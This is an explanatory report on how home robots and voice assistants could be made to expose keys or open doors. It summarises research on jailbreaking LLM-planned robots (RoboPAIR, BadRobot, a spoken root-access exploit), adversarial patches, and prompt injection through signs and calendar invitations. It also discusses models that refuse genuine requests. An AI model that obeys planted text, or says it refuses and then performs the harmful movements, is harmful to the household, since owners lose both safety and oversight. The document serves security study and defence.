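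Some other locks use keys whose cuts vary in more than depth. The American company Medeco also varies the angle and spacing of the cuts. WIRED's *Medeco Readies Assembly-Line Fix for DefCon Lock Hack* (2007) put the number of variations at more than a million. A picture taken straight from the side might miss the angles, so a robot would need a sharper and better-placed camera than for an ordinary key. Based on a few early trials by hand, Laxton and colleagues nevertheless believed that a photograph from a suitable position could reveal the angles.

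The number of possible codes does not affect whether a camera can read one. The researchers in the WIRED article used a computer and the small inaccuracies in every lock to cover Medeco's codes with fewer than a dozen keys. They were studying bumping, in which someone strikes a specially cut key to make the pins jump, and did not need a picture of anyone's key.

Laxton and colleagues also proposed keys with a raised wall on each side of the cuts, and transparent keys that would be difficult to photograph. They considered both stopgaps because the code would still be on the outside of the key. They thought a key has to contain something a camera cannot see. Many car keys have a chip that the car checks before the engine will start, and Medeco was already selling a door lock based on the same idea in 2008. A fully electronic lock has no bitting to photograph, but it has other weaknesses.

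For most households, the simplest precaution is to keep keys out of sight of any camera, in a drawer, a bag or a closed box. Keys on a hook by the front door hang side-on to any passing camera, and a humanoid robot is tall enough to view them straight on. Photographs posted online can also expose keys. Savage noticed that people who share pictures of the contents of their bags often blur anything private but leave the keys visible.

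If an owner learns that an intruder had access to a robot that could have filmed the keys up close, a locksmith can replace the lock's pins so that it needs a key with different cuts. Any copy of the old key then stops working.

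## Jailbreaking a robot's language model

Robots that follow requests in ordinary language rely on an AI model, and often the main obstacle to a harmful request is the model's training to refuse it. Someone who gets round that training may be able to make a robot film a key or open a door without breaking into its computer. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly got round it on laboratory robots and on a commercial robot dog. In late 2025 a Chinese team used a single sentence to gain root access to a Unitree humanoid.

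### How a request becomes a movement

Many robots use an LLM as a planner, which writes instructions for the rest of the robot to carry out. Suppose an owner asks such a robot to check whether the back door is shut:

1. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text.
2. The robot's software sends the text to the LLM along with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the maker. It describes the robot's role, its rules and the functions it can use, such as walking a given distance or taking a picture.
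3. The LLM writes a reply, which typically contains a sentence for the robot to speak and a list of functions to run.
4. An ordinary program reads the list and runs each function, and the motor controllers work out how to move the legs.
5. The results, such as a picture of the door, go back to the LLM, which can plan the next step.

Robey explains in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* that the LLM in this design translates a request into code that the robot can run. It does not control the motors itself. Unitree's Go2 robot dog had 24 Python functions for its LLM to choose from. The available functions limit what a jailbreak can achieve, unless one of them is very broad.

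A VLA works without such a list. It takes camera images, the robot's current position and an instruction, and produces a short series of numbers, such as changes in the gripper's position. The robot carries out these movements, takes new images and repeats the process. Some recent models, called world action models, also predict how the scene will change. A maker can also use an LLM to plan the steps and a VLA to perform them.

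### Why refusing in words is not enough

Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and a robot that uses a chatbot's LLM as its planner inherits this training. The training had some effect in the early experiments, where robots refused most openly harmful requests. But it mainly teaches a model to recognise harmful text, and a list of robot functions seldom looks harmful. Walking forward, for example, is dangerous only if someone is in the way, and a model cannot tell that from the word "forward".

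Another weakness is that the reply's spoken sentence and its list of functions are separate, so the program in step 4 may run the functions whatever the sentence says. An LLM can therefore decline a request and still list the movements that carry it out, and an owner who hears the refusal has little reason to check what the robot does next. In *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 refused in words to attack a person with a knife but included the corresponding movement in its plan. Sinha and colleagues call such a mismatch "reasoning-action misalignment" and warn that it makes oversight harder.

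A VLA that produces only movements can't refuse in words, so it could decline a request only by staying still or doing something harmless. Its training may not prepare it for that. Sinha and colleagues observe that current datasets consist mostly of experts completing tasks successfully, which gives a model few examples of when to stop. An LLM in front of the VLA can screen requests, but any request it lets through will probably reach a model that hasn't been trained to refuse.

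### RoboPAIR

In October 2024, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, which introduced an automated attack called RoboPAIR. They adapted it from PAIR, an attack on chatbots in which an attacker LLM writes a prompt for the target and a judge LLM scores the target's response from one to ten. The attacker then uses the score to write a better prompt.

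PAIR did poorly against robots. Its prompts tended to produce stories or explanations, and when they did produce code, the code often called functions that the robot did not have. The version adapted for robots therefore gave the attacker a description of the robot's functions and told the judge to look for code as well as harmful text. It also added a syntax checker, an LLM that scored whether the robot could run the response. GPT-4 served as attacker, judge and syntax checker. The search ended when the judge's and syntax checker's scores both reached ten, or after ten rounds, and two human experts then checked the results.

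The team chose three targets that gave an attacker different levels of access:

- Dolphins, an Nvidia model for self-driving cars, is open source, so the attacker had the complete model. It received short video clips and wrote driving plans, and no car moved.
- The Jackal, a wheeled research robot from Clearpath Robotics, used GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker knew the system prompt and the robot's design but could not change its ordinary navigation software.
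- The Unitree Go2 was a commercial product that used GPT-3.5, and the attacker could only send it requests.

Each target was tested on seven harmful tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks for the Jackal and the Go2 included blocking an emergency exit, searching for weapons, entering a forbidden area, secretly watching people and colliding with someone. Entering a forbidden area and secretly watching people are the closest to what an intruder might want in a home. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of 35.

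| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| After a refusal, the same request with fewer details | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Jailbreak template written by hand | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

RoboPAIR succeeded in every attempt on all three targets. For the simple method in the second row, the researchers asked a robot that had refused for the same action again, but left out the details that made it sound harmful. This worked in 101 of 105 attempts and needed no special software. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated attacks are necessary, and they conclude that robots controlled by LLMs are "fundamentally unaligned".

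The same result shows that some of the successful attacks involved little harm. To "deliver a bomb", the Go2 had to walk forward one metre and sit down, and a robot dog that refused to do this would be useless. The researchers had said in their first request what the movement was for, but the robot did not connect this with the second request, though a person probably would have.

In another attack on the Go2, the researchers read aloud code that combined the robot's own functions, and the robot carried out the tasks in all 35 attempts. One of the 24 functions controlled obstacle avoidance, so the researchers could make the robot switch it off and walk into things in its path.

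The Go2 attack took preparation beyond sending the robot requests. The researchers first got the robot to recite its system prompt, which included an instruction in Chinese to behave "coquettishly". They then searched for jailbreaks on their own computers, using OpenAI's models and the same system prompt, and read the successful ones aloud into Unitree's phone app. A visitor would have needed a phone connected to the robot to repeat that last step in the same way.

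The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also several generations old, so the success rates do not predict how a robot bought in 2026 would respond. Robey and colleagues identified the Go2's model partly by asking the robot, which is weak evidence because LLMs often give wrong answers about themselves. They also considered the feature's release date and repeated the search with GPT-4, which gave the same 100% success rate. There is little comparable evidence for newer planners. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested text planted in a robot's surroundings. These attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, close to the 27.0% on the older GPT-4o, but only 5.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-32B. A newer model is therefore not necessarily safer.

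### BadRobot

Zhang and colleagues released BadRobot in July 2024, three months before RoboPAIR, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the robot's model and could only talk to it, as any user might. They wrote 277 harmful requests in seven categories, including physical harm, privacy violations, fraud and sabotage.

Researchers first tried 100 published chatbot jailbreaks of five types, which produced harmful actions 1% to 14% of the time, depending on the type, compared with 25% for direct requests. The jailbreaks conflicted with the LLM's role as a robot, so it sometimes agreed to a harmful request but replied with only text and no movements.

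The team then designed attacks around three weaknesses. First, an attacker can give the LLM a harmful role that still fits a robot, so that both its words and its actions become harmful. Second, an attacker can exploit the gap between the LLM's words and its actions. An extra instruction about the format of the reply made the LLM more likely to list the movements even when it refused in words. Third, LLMs often fail to foresee the consequences of an action. One refused a request to poison someone but accepted one that described only the physical movement involved.

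The table shows how often each model produced a harmful action plan.

| Model | Direct request | Harmful role | Gap between words and actions | Rephrased request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Yi-vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |

GPT-4o, the newest of the three OpenAI models, resisted best, but each attack still worked about half the time. For privacy violations, the category most relevant to a home, it complied with 2% of direct requests and 49% of rephrased ones. A low rate does not always mean that a model is safer, since a weak model such as LLaVA may fail to write a usable plan.

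The researchers also tested two real robot arms with GPT-4-turbo as the planner. Under attack, the arms carried out 68.57% of the harmful requests, which matches 24 of 35 attempts, compared with about eight of 35 for direct requests. The sample was small, and the arms were on a laboratory table. In simulation, the team attacked a planner for household chores with requests that included secretly filming someone in the shower.

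When the team added a check that compared the spoken reply with the planned actions, the success rate of the attack that exploits mismatches between them fell from 36% to 21% on LLaVA. The check barely affected rephrased requests, probably because the words and actions agreed and both seemed harmless.

### Attacks on models that produce movements directly

Some attacks on VLAs and world action models are meant to make the robot perform a dangerous movement, as a jailbreak does, but many only make it fail at its task. Papers report an "attack success rate" for both, so the percentages are not comparable.

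In *JailWAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write descriptions of dangerous manoeuvres and gave these as instructions to a world action model, which predicted the robot's movements. Their software charted each predicted path, and a small AI model classified each chart as safe behaviour, motion failure or catastrophic risk. The researchers ran only the suspicious cases in a full physics simulation, where human experts judged the outcome.

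The attack succeeded in 84.2% of cases on the model LingBot-VA. But Liu and colleagues counted motion failures as successes, including cases in which the arm froze or repeated the same movement. If someone asks an arm to swing wildly and it freezes, that may be the closest such a model can get to refusing. The 84.2% therefore does not measure how often the arm could have hurt someone, and the tests did not use a physical robot.

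Other attacks change what the camera sees rather than the instruction. An attacker uses a computer to adjust a printed pattern until it makes the model produce the wrong movements. This is easiest with a copy of the model, but an attacker without one can still test patterns and observe the results.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports such an attack on OpenVLA, an open research model. When the attacker had full access to the model, the attack succeeded every time in a standard set of simulated tasks. Without that access, it succeeded 86.0% of the time with simulated patches and 79.3% with physical ones. These rates include ordinary failures. The robot failed 23.5% of its tasks without any patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, so the attack's pattern accounts for roughly half of the 79.3%.

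The same study shows that an attacker can choose the movement. A real robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket when the researchers held a printed patch in front of its camera. The arm moved to the position they had chosen and stayed there until they removed the patch, then resumed its task. Showing the patch again had the same effect.

Two other studies measured how much an attack disrupts a robot's work. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a real arm running OpenVLA attempted two tasks 50 times each, with and without a printed patch. The patch reduced its success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a ball with a specially designed surface in view of robots using two other models, Pi0 and RDT. The ball reduced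 average success rates by 31.2% to 39.9%, and to almost zero in complex scenes.

A visitor could leave a patterned ball in a living room without attracting attention, because it could pass for a toy. However, making a robot drop the laundry would be of little use to a burglar. The arm that moved to a chosen position is more worrying, but it held one pose, and opening a door requires a long series of movements that respond to the door. These experiments also used research models on laboratory arms or in simulation. According to *SoK*, attacks through instructions often need no inside knowledge of the model, but researchers have likewise tested them only on specific tasks, platforms and simulations.

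### DARKNAVY's sentence

In late 2025, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security company DARKNAVY used a spoken command to take over a Unitree humanoid on stage at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), the robot cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) and the flaw was in its built-in AI agent, the software that lets an LLM act on requests. OODA Loop reports in *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* that such flaws let attackers seize full control through voice commands or wireless links.

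The researchers gave more detail in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao explain that one spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the agent and let them run their own commands with root access. According to heise's *39C3*, the G1 uses ChatGPT's language model to interpret spoken requests, and root access let the attackers intercept the video from its head camera. Speaking the sentence directly to the robot is a jailbreak, though heise and the researchers also use the term prompt injection.

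#### From jailbreak to computer intrusion

The attack on the G1 was more serious than RoboPAIR's attack on the Go2 because the G1's agent could evidently pass text to the operating system as a command, and it did so with full administrator rights. RoboPAIR could combine the Go2's functions, for instance to walk somewhere and take a picture, but each harmful act needed another request.

The sentence therefore had much the same effect as the doctored Wi-Fi password in UniPwn. Once the command has run, the intruder no longer needs the language model.

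Refusal training is a poor defence on its own because an attacker can keep trying. If a model gives in to 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a 1 − 0.95^14 = 51% chance of succeeding at least once. If each success produces only one movement, the owner may notice and stop the robot, but one success is enough to gain lasting root access if the agent's account allows it. A maker can prevent this by giving the agent a short list of functions and an account with few rights.

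Refusal training may also work better in some languages than in others. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* found that speaking different languages to the Go2 could bypass its safety rules, though not consistently. The study nevertheless concluded that the robot's main risks came from the systems around the model, such as its Bluetooth set-up and cloud accounts. DARKNAVY's attack supports this view, because the damage depended on the access rights of the agent's software.

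Taking control of a robot's computer can also put people in physical danger. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 17 December 2025) describes a demonstration in which Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot then stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that an attacker first gains remote control, then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. Qiao does not say whether Qu got in by voice, so this may have been a different attack.

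Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025. It told the researchers that it could not fix another flaw, in the radio link to the G1's handheld controller, until the next generation of hardware. It is unclear whether the company has fixed the flaw in the agent.

### Who can speak to the robot

A spoken jailbreak may add little risk, because the attacker must be close enough for the robot to hear, and a person inside the house can already take the keys or open the door. Robey and colleagues accept that the need for physical access makes their attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 much harder to carry out. Zhang and colleagues go further, writing in their ethics statement that BadRobot requires "expert-level physical access". That seems inconsistent with their experiments, in which the attacker only talks to the robot.

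The objection is convincing when a jailbreak only makes the robot move. A dinner guest who talks a robot dog into entering the bedroom could have opened the bedroom door themselves. The objection is much weaker when the jailbreak gives root access, because the guest can then keep watching through the robot's camera after going home. A guest could also hide a camera, but would have to buy it, conceal it and keep it powered. The robot's camera is already there, and nobody would find it suspicious.

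Guests, cleaners and tradespeople can attempt a jailbreak unless the robot accepts requests only through a phone linked to the owner's account or reliably recognises the owner's voice. A cleaner who works alone in the house every week has more opportunity than a dinner guest and can try many sentences without anyone hearing.

A child in the household usually has permission to talk to the robot and may mean no harm. Sinha and colleagues note that ordinary users may stumble on unsafe behaviour through creative requests. Children who hear "no" often ask again in a different way, and RoboPAIR used a similar method that worked in 101 of 105 attempts. If a parent has told the robot not to unlock a cupboard for a child, the LLM may be the only thing enforcing that rule.

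A passer-by normally can't jailbreak a home robot by talking to it. The robot would have to be near the door or an open window, and neighbours might notice someone shouting through the letterbox. This changes if the owner lets the robot answer the door, as 1X has promised NEO will do for guests, because the robot then has to listen to strangers.

An attacker who can't speak to a robot in the home may still be able to send it text over the internet. DARKNAVY's sentence also worked when typed, and Qu and colleagues say that combining it with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service gave them a way to reach any Unitree robot connected to the internet. Unitree added an ownership check to a cloud service in 2026, but it is unclear whether that fixed the flaw they used.

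Jailbreaking is not a risk for a robot vacuum that recognises only a fixed list of spoken commands, because it has no language model. A guest can do little more than tell it to start cleaning.

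## Planted instructions and control of door locks

A jailbreak needs someone to speak or type to the robot. With prompt injection, an attacker can plant the instructions beforehand, for example in a parcel label or a calendar entry, and need not be present when the owner asks for an ordinary chore. In 2025 researchers used this method to open the windows of an apartment through Google's AI assistant. They did not try a door lock, so judging the risk to a front door requires assessing each step of such an attack.

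### How planted text becomes a command

Suppose an owner asks a humanoid robot to bring in the parcel on the doormat:

1. The robot's software places the request after the maker's system prompt.
2. The robot photographs the parcel. Its software adds the picture, or the words that a text-recognition program finds in it, to the same input.
3. The model receives everything as one long sequence. Markers may show where each part begins, but no fixed rule inside the model stops it from acting on words in the wrong part. It has only learned in training to give some parts more weight.
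4. The model writes the next step. If the label contains a sentence addressed to the robot, the model may treat it as part of the chore and call a function that the owner never asked for.
5. The program that runs the function cannot tell whether the owner's request or the label led the model to choose it.

The weakness is in step 3. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes prompt injection to these models processing instructions and untrusted data in the same context. *Skill-Inject* (2026) reports that the security organisation OWASP ranks it as the top threat to LLM applications.

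UniPwn, the Bluetooth attack that hid a command in a Wi-Fi password, exploited a similar confusion between data and commands. A programmer can fix that flaw by checking the password for characters that have a special meaning. Checking a parcel label is much harder, because an order in plain English contains no such characters.

Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when malicious instructions come from outside material such as a web page or a sign. Direct prompt injection is when the user supplies the malicious instructions, much as in a jailbreak.

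In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested both kinds in a simulated home kitchen, where GPT-4o-mini planned the actions of one or more robots. For the indirect kind, they added text to the list of things a robot could see, to represent a printed notice on a counter or a label on an appliance. Some of the text was a plain order, and some was worded as an urgent system message or a warning about contaminated items. The instructions were to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in the microwave and close the door, a task that takes four steps in the right order.

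The planted text led robots to attempt the harmful actions and to finish less of their real work. It could also affect robots that had not encountered it, because the model chose the next action for all of them in response to a single request. Giving each robot its own request reduced the problem but did not remove it. Few homes will have several humanoids soon, but the same could happen if one model runs a robot, the lights and a lock.

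The attack was easier in the simulation than it would be in a real kitchen, because the researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, and they assumed that the system had no safety filters. They ran each attack only five times.

### Signs that redirect a robot

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested printed and digital signs on four systems that use an AI model to interpret camera pictures:

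- A drone had to make an emergency landing and choose between a safe roof and a dangerous one.
- DriveLM, a driving system, answered questions about the road and then picked an action such as braking.
- CloudTrack, a search system for drones, looked for a particular police car.
- A small robotic car drove along a university hallway with another vehicle blocking its way.

Only the hallway test used a physical machine. The drone tests ran in simulators, and the driving test used real road photographs. The researchers ran each system with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5, a smaller open model.

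#### How the researchers chose the signs

Signs with written orders often failed. DriveLM ignored two signs that told it to drive on while pedestrians were crossing, but it obeyed one of them after the researchers slightly changed the colours. They therefore automated the search for effective signs in two stages.

In the first stage, an attacker LLM generated short commands and refined them using the target model's answers. The process resembled RoboPAIR, except that the software pasted each command into several pictures. This produced a list of ten phrases.

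In the second stage, an optimiser tried random combinations of phrase, lettering colour and, in most tests, background colour. It kept the combinations that worked on the most pictures and drew the next batch mainly from similar ones. After several rounds, this produced one sign that worked from many viewpoints, which is useful to an attacker who rarely knows exactly what the robot will see.

The wording mattered most. In the landing test with GPT-4o, well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.75% of the time in optimised colours. Poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even in optimised colours. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the lead researchers, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, published in early 2026, that the team does not yet understand why such models respond as they do.

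#### How often the signs worked

The table gives results on pictures that the researchers had not used to design the signs. The "no sign" columns show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer when the picture contained no sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
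| Search for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o was more vulnerable than the smaller model, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better reading of text. InternVL's driving result seems less impressive when compared with its error rate without a sign, which was only about 18 percentage points lower.

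The paper's summary gives slightly different figures of up to 95.5% for the police car, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for landing. UC Santa Cruz gives 68.1% for landing. The differences are too small to change the conclusion.

The researchers took photographs with the robotic car's camera and counted a success whenever the model answered that the car should proceed, so the figures for the car do not count collisions. In one case, GPT-4o's answer said that moving forward might cause a crash, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe. The closest test to a complete attack was a simulated flight, in which the drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign but landed on the dangerous roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

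#### From a hallway to a home

These rates probably overstate the danger to a home robot. A driving system has to obey signs, which makes false signs effective, but a home robot has little reason to follow instructions on a poster. In the 2026 tests on robot-arm planners, planted text worked on GPT-4o only 27.0% of the time. But a home robot does have to read some text, such as a recipe or the owner's note on the fridge, and an attacker could imitate the note.

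Burbano and colleagues also gave their attacker considerable help, since the attacker knew the system prompt and could test signs on the same model beforehand. Both are possible with a commercial robot. The RoboPAIR team, for example, got a Unitree robot dog to recite its system prompt.

People can also see a sign. The team partly got round this by writing signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, all of which could fool DriveLM. A delivery label or a leaflet pushed through the letterbox would attract less attention than a poster, but the robot would have to look at it closely.

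An attacker with access to the robot's connection to its cloud model could alter the camera pictures directly, without hanging up a sign. Sinha and colleagues give the example of erasing a warning sign from the pictures so that a robot enters a dangerous area. They also warn that someone could poison a model's training data so that an innocent-looking phrase later suppresses its safety behaviour. Neither scenario comes from an experiment.

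Burbano and colleagues think that accepting instructions only from known people would be impractical in a street, where a robot may need to obey a stranger directing traffic. They say such a rule could work in a household with a smart speaker.

### The calendar invitation that opened the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which was already in public use. Gemini can read a user's calendar and email, open apps on an Android phone and operate household devices through Google Home.

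In Gemini, an orchestrator model divides requests among specialised programs called agents. Google had tried to contain attacks by keeping each agent's working material private and allowing only the orchestrator to start another agent. But the calendar agent has to report event titles to the orchestrator, and anyone who can send an invitation can write its title.

The attack on household devices took four steps:

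1. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, and the title entered the conversation.
3. The planted text told Gemini to do nothing until the victim next wrote an everyday word such as "thanks".
4. The victim thanked Gemini, which then sent a command to Google Home.

In separate demonstrations, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights. The victim did not have to click a link or install anything. Other invitations made the phone join a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or open a website that revealed the user's approximate location.

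The attacker needed a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation. The invitation also had to reach the calendar. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The known-sender setting does not stop a former partner or colleague, who may also know where the victim lives.

None of the 14 attack scenarios involved a lock, although Nassi and colleagues list locks among the devices that Google Home can control and describe a burglar who wants to unlock doors. They filmed the attacks on their own accounts but did not report how often attempts failed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which classifies such attacks, notes that the assistant reads the planted text when the user asks about the calendar, and even then the text may not take effect.

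An open ground-floor window is almost as useful to a burglar as an open door, so the researchers rated the threat to the user's safety as "severe". They rated the attack as a whole "critical" because someone could also photograph the user at home through the open windows. The attack only works in a home with motorised windows connected to Google Home, which are probably much rarer than smart locks.

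#### What Google changed

The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then made several changes:

- Gemini asks for explicit approval before potentially risky operations, including control of devices and actions that cross from one app to another.
- A classifier, a program trained to recognise malicious instructions, filters outside content.
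- Gemini detects and removes suspicious links more reliably.

Google re-ran the original attacks and many variations to test the changes. In its statement, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them, and does not say whether unlocking a door always counts as a risky operation.

Nassi and colleagues estimated that good safeguards would reduce the risk of the window attack from critical to medium. They based this on scores for safeguards they had proposed themselves, which overlap only partly with Google's, and did not attack the repaired system.

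### When the television gives an order

A home assistant with cameras and microphones also picks up orders that no attacker planted. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed 17 short scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In 14 of them the right response was to take no action, for example because the speech came from the television or one resident was talking to another. The other three, including a fall, called for action.

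The researchers compared AI models with simple detectors that react to a wake word, a body position or a phrase on a screen. They did not run any real detectors, but inferred from the detectors' rules that they would have acted in all 17 scenes.

The AI models, by contrast, often failed to act when they should have. Most versions acted wrongly in no more than one of the 14 scenes, but nearly all failed to carry out any genuine request, and every version missed the fall. A model that also received a written transcript of the sound acted wrongly in four scenes because the transcripts contained errors.

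A model that refuses almost every request can keep a door locked, but this is unlikely to last in a product, because owners who are repeatedly refused will want a less strict setting. The test was also too small to show that the cautious models are safe. Even with no wrong actions in 14 scenes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. The scenes tested ordinary household confusion more than determined attackers, and the device actions the paper describes include turning off a light and calling a contact but not opening a lock.

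### What stands between a voice and a smart lock

A smart lock has a motor that turns the bolt. The owner usually controls it from the lock maker's app and can also link it to a voice assistant. When someone asks a smart speaker to unlock the door, the assistant turns the speech into a command and passes it to the lock maker's service. The assistant or the lock maker can ask for a spoken PIN, require approval on a phone, or check whose voice it is.

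Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues examined these checks in *Light Commands* (2020), a study they made public in November 2019. Their results do not describe today's products, but they show how each kind of check can fail.

| Check | How it worked in 2019 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken PIN, August lock with Google Assistant | The lock maker set the rules and allowed PINs of one to six digits | Unlimited guesses with no delay |
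| Spoken PIN, Alexa | After three wrong tries, the user had to use the phone app | Anyone listening could learn the PIN |
| Phone approval | Siri and the Alexa app required an unlocked phone for sensitive commands | Smart speakers had no such screen to unlock |
| Voice match on smart speakers | Off by default, and used mainly to personalise replies | Unknown voices could still request unlocking |
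| Voice match on phones | Android phones and iPhones checked only the wake word, such as "Hey Siri" | A synthetic or recorded wake word was enough |

The August lock shows why a limit on guesses matters. The researchers wrote a program that spoke four-digit PINs in a synthetic voice to a Google Home speaker, one after another, until the door unlocked. Each try took about 13 seconds, so trying all 10,000 PINs would take about 36 hours. With Alexa's limit of three tries before the phone app is required, a random guesser would have had a 3 in 10,000 chance of unlocking the door.

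Some connected devices had no PIN. The researchers found that assistants often opened garage doors without one. A third-party service for Tesla cars also unlocked the cars on a spoken command alone.

#### Speaking with a laser

The study is best known for using a laser to send commands into the house. The small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as well as sound. The researchers varied the laser's brightness in step with a recorded command, and the microphone produced the same signal as if someone had spoken.

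Researchers used a 5-milliwatt laser, about as strong as a laser pointer, to control some smart speakers from 110 metres away along a corridor. They also sent a command from a bell tower through a closed double-glazed window to a Google Home speaker 75 metres away. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and careful aim, so moving the speaker away from the window stops the attack.

#### Changes since 2019

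In a conference talk with the same title as the *Light Commands* paper, Rampazzi (2020), one of the researchers, listed the improvements that followed, including stronger authorisation checks and limits on PIN guessing. She warned that assistants still carried out some device commands without any security check. In 2025, Google added approval for some device commands given through Gemini. Owners can find out what their own lock requires by asking the assistant to open it, or preferably by having someone who has never used the assistant ask.

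### Three routes to an open door

Researchers have demonstrated many of the steps needed to open a front door through a robot, but there seems to be no public demonstration of a complete attack. An outsider might trick a robot into sending an unlock command to a smart lock, use its speaker to tell a voice assistant to unlock the door, or make it turn the latch itself. In each case, someone also has to be outside at the right time to walk in.

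#### The robot calls the smart lock

The attacker plants text where the robot will read it, and the robot's own software unlocks the door.

| What the attack requires | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The owner has given the robot's AI access to the lock | Conjecture. Some 1X staff run their homes through NEO heads, but it is unclear whether that includes locks |
| Planted text reaches the model | Demonstrated with printed signs and calendar titles |
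| The model obeys the text and operates a device | Demonstrated by Nassi and colleagues with windows, a boiler and lights, and in simulation with kitchen robots |
| The lock opens without a PIN or a person's approval | Conjecture for current products |

The attack is most likely to fail at the approval step. If the lock asks the owner to confirm on a phone, the attack fails unless the owner taps "yes" out of habit. A PIN helps less if the owner has given it to the robot for letting in the cleaner, because the robot can then supply the PIN.

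A robot that answers the door would suit this attack well, because an attacker holding a parcel could show it the label and walk in as soon as the lock opened. An attacker could plant a calendar entry from anywhere, but would not know exactly when the owner would ask about the day's events.

An intruder with root access to the robot would not have to trick the model, and could use the smart-home login directly if the robot stores it. None of the break-ins to home robots so far has involved a door lock.

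#### The robot speaks to a voice assistant

This attack works even if the robot has no hands, no AI model and no link to the lock. The intruder must be able to control the robot's speaker, and a smart speaker must be within earshot.

Intruders have already spoken through home robots, as in the Ecovacs hijackings of 2024. Using one device to give voice commands to another is also an old idea. Sugawara and colleagues cite earlier phone apps that played synthetic commands to nearby voice assistants.

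The assistant then has to accept the voice. In 2019, Google Home and Alexa speakers let unknown voices ask for a door to be unlocked. A robot could get much closer to the speakers than a laser could, and it could also pick up their replies, so the intruder would know whether a command had worked.

If the lock needs a PIN, guessing it takes too long or is stopped by a limit on attempts. An attacker has a better chance of getting the PIN through the robot's microphone, which could pick up the owner saying it. The microphone might also record the owner saying the wake word, which would have been enough to pass the voice check on phones in 2019. Nobody has demonstrated either attack with a home robot.

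The greatest uncertainty is what smart speakers and locks now require before unlocking a door. If they require approval on the owner's phone every time, this attack fails too. If they accept any voice that gives the right PIN, an intruder who controls a robot vacuum might succeed while nobody is home to hear it speak.

#### The robot turns the latch

A robot with hands might open an ordinary lock from the inside, where many doors have a knob or lever instead of a keyhole. This could happen in a home without a smart lock or voice assistant. But the robot would need to be charged, free to reach the door, and strong and precise enough to turn the latch and pull the door at the same time.

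Researchers have taken over Unitree humanoids, gaining root access through both UniPwn and DARKNAVY's spoken sentence. But an intruder who controls the motors would still need a way to make the robot use a door, either by steering it while watching through its cameras, as a remote operator does, or by using a door-opening function that the maker has already built.

There is little evidence on whether home robots' hands can undo door locks. The toy humanoid in the 2009 experiments was too weak to open a door, and the claims that NEO can open one do not show that it can undo a stiff latch or a second bolt.

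If the robot has a door-opening function, planted text or a jailbreak could be enough to open a door, because the model would only have to call that function. Without one, the attacker would have to make the robot perform each movement separately, which is much harder.

Today's humanoids are slow, but this would matter less in a break-in than in a chore, because a burglar outside an empty house could wait while the robot tried the latch several times. A lock that needs a key on the inside would stop the robot, unless the family keeps the key within reach so that they can get out in a fire.

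## How robot makers and large technology firms have handled home data

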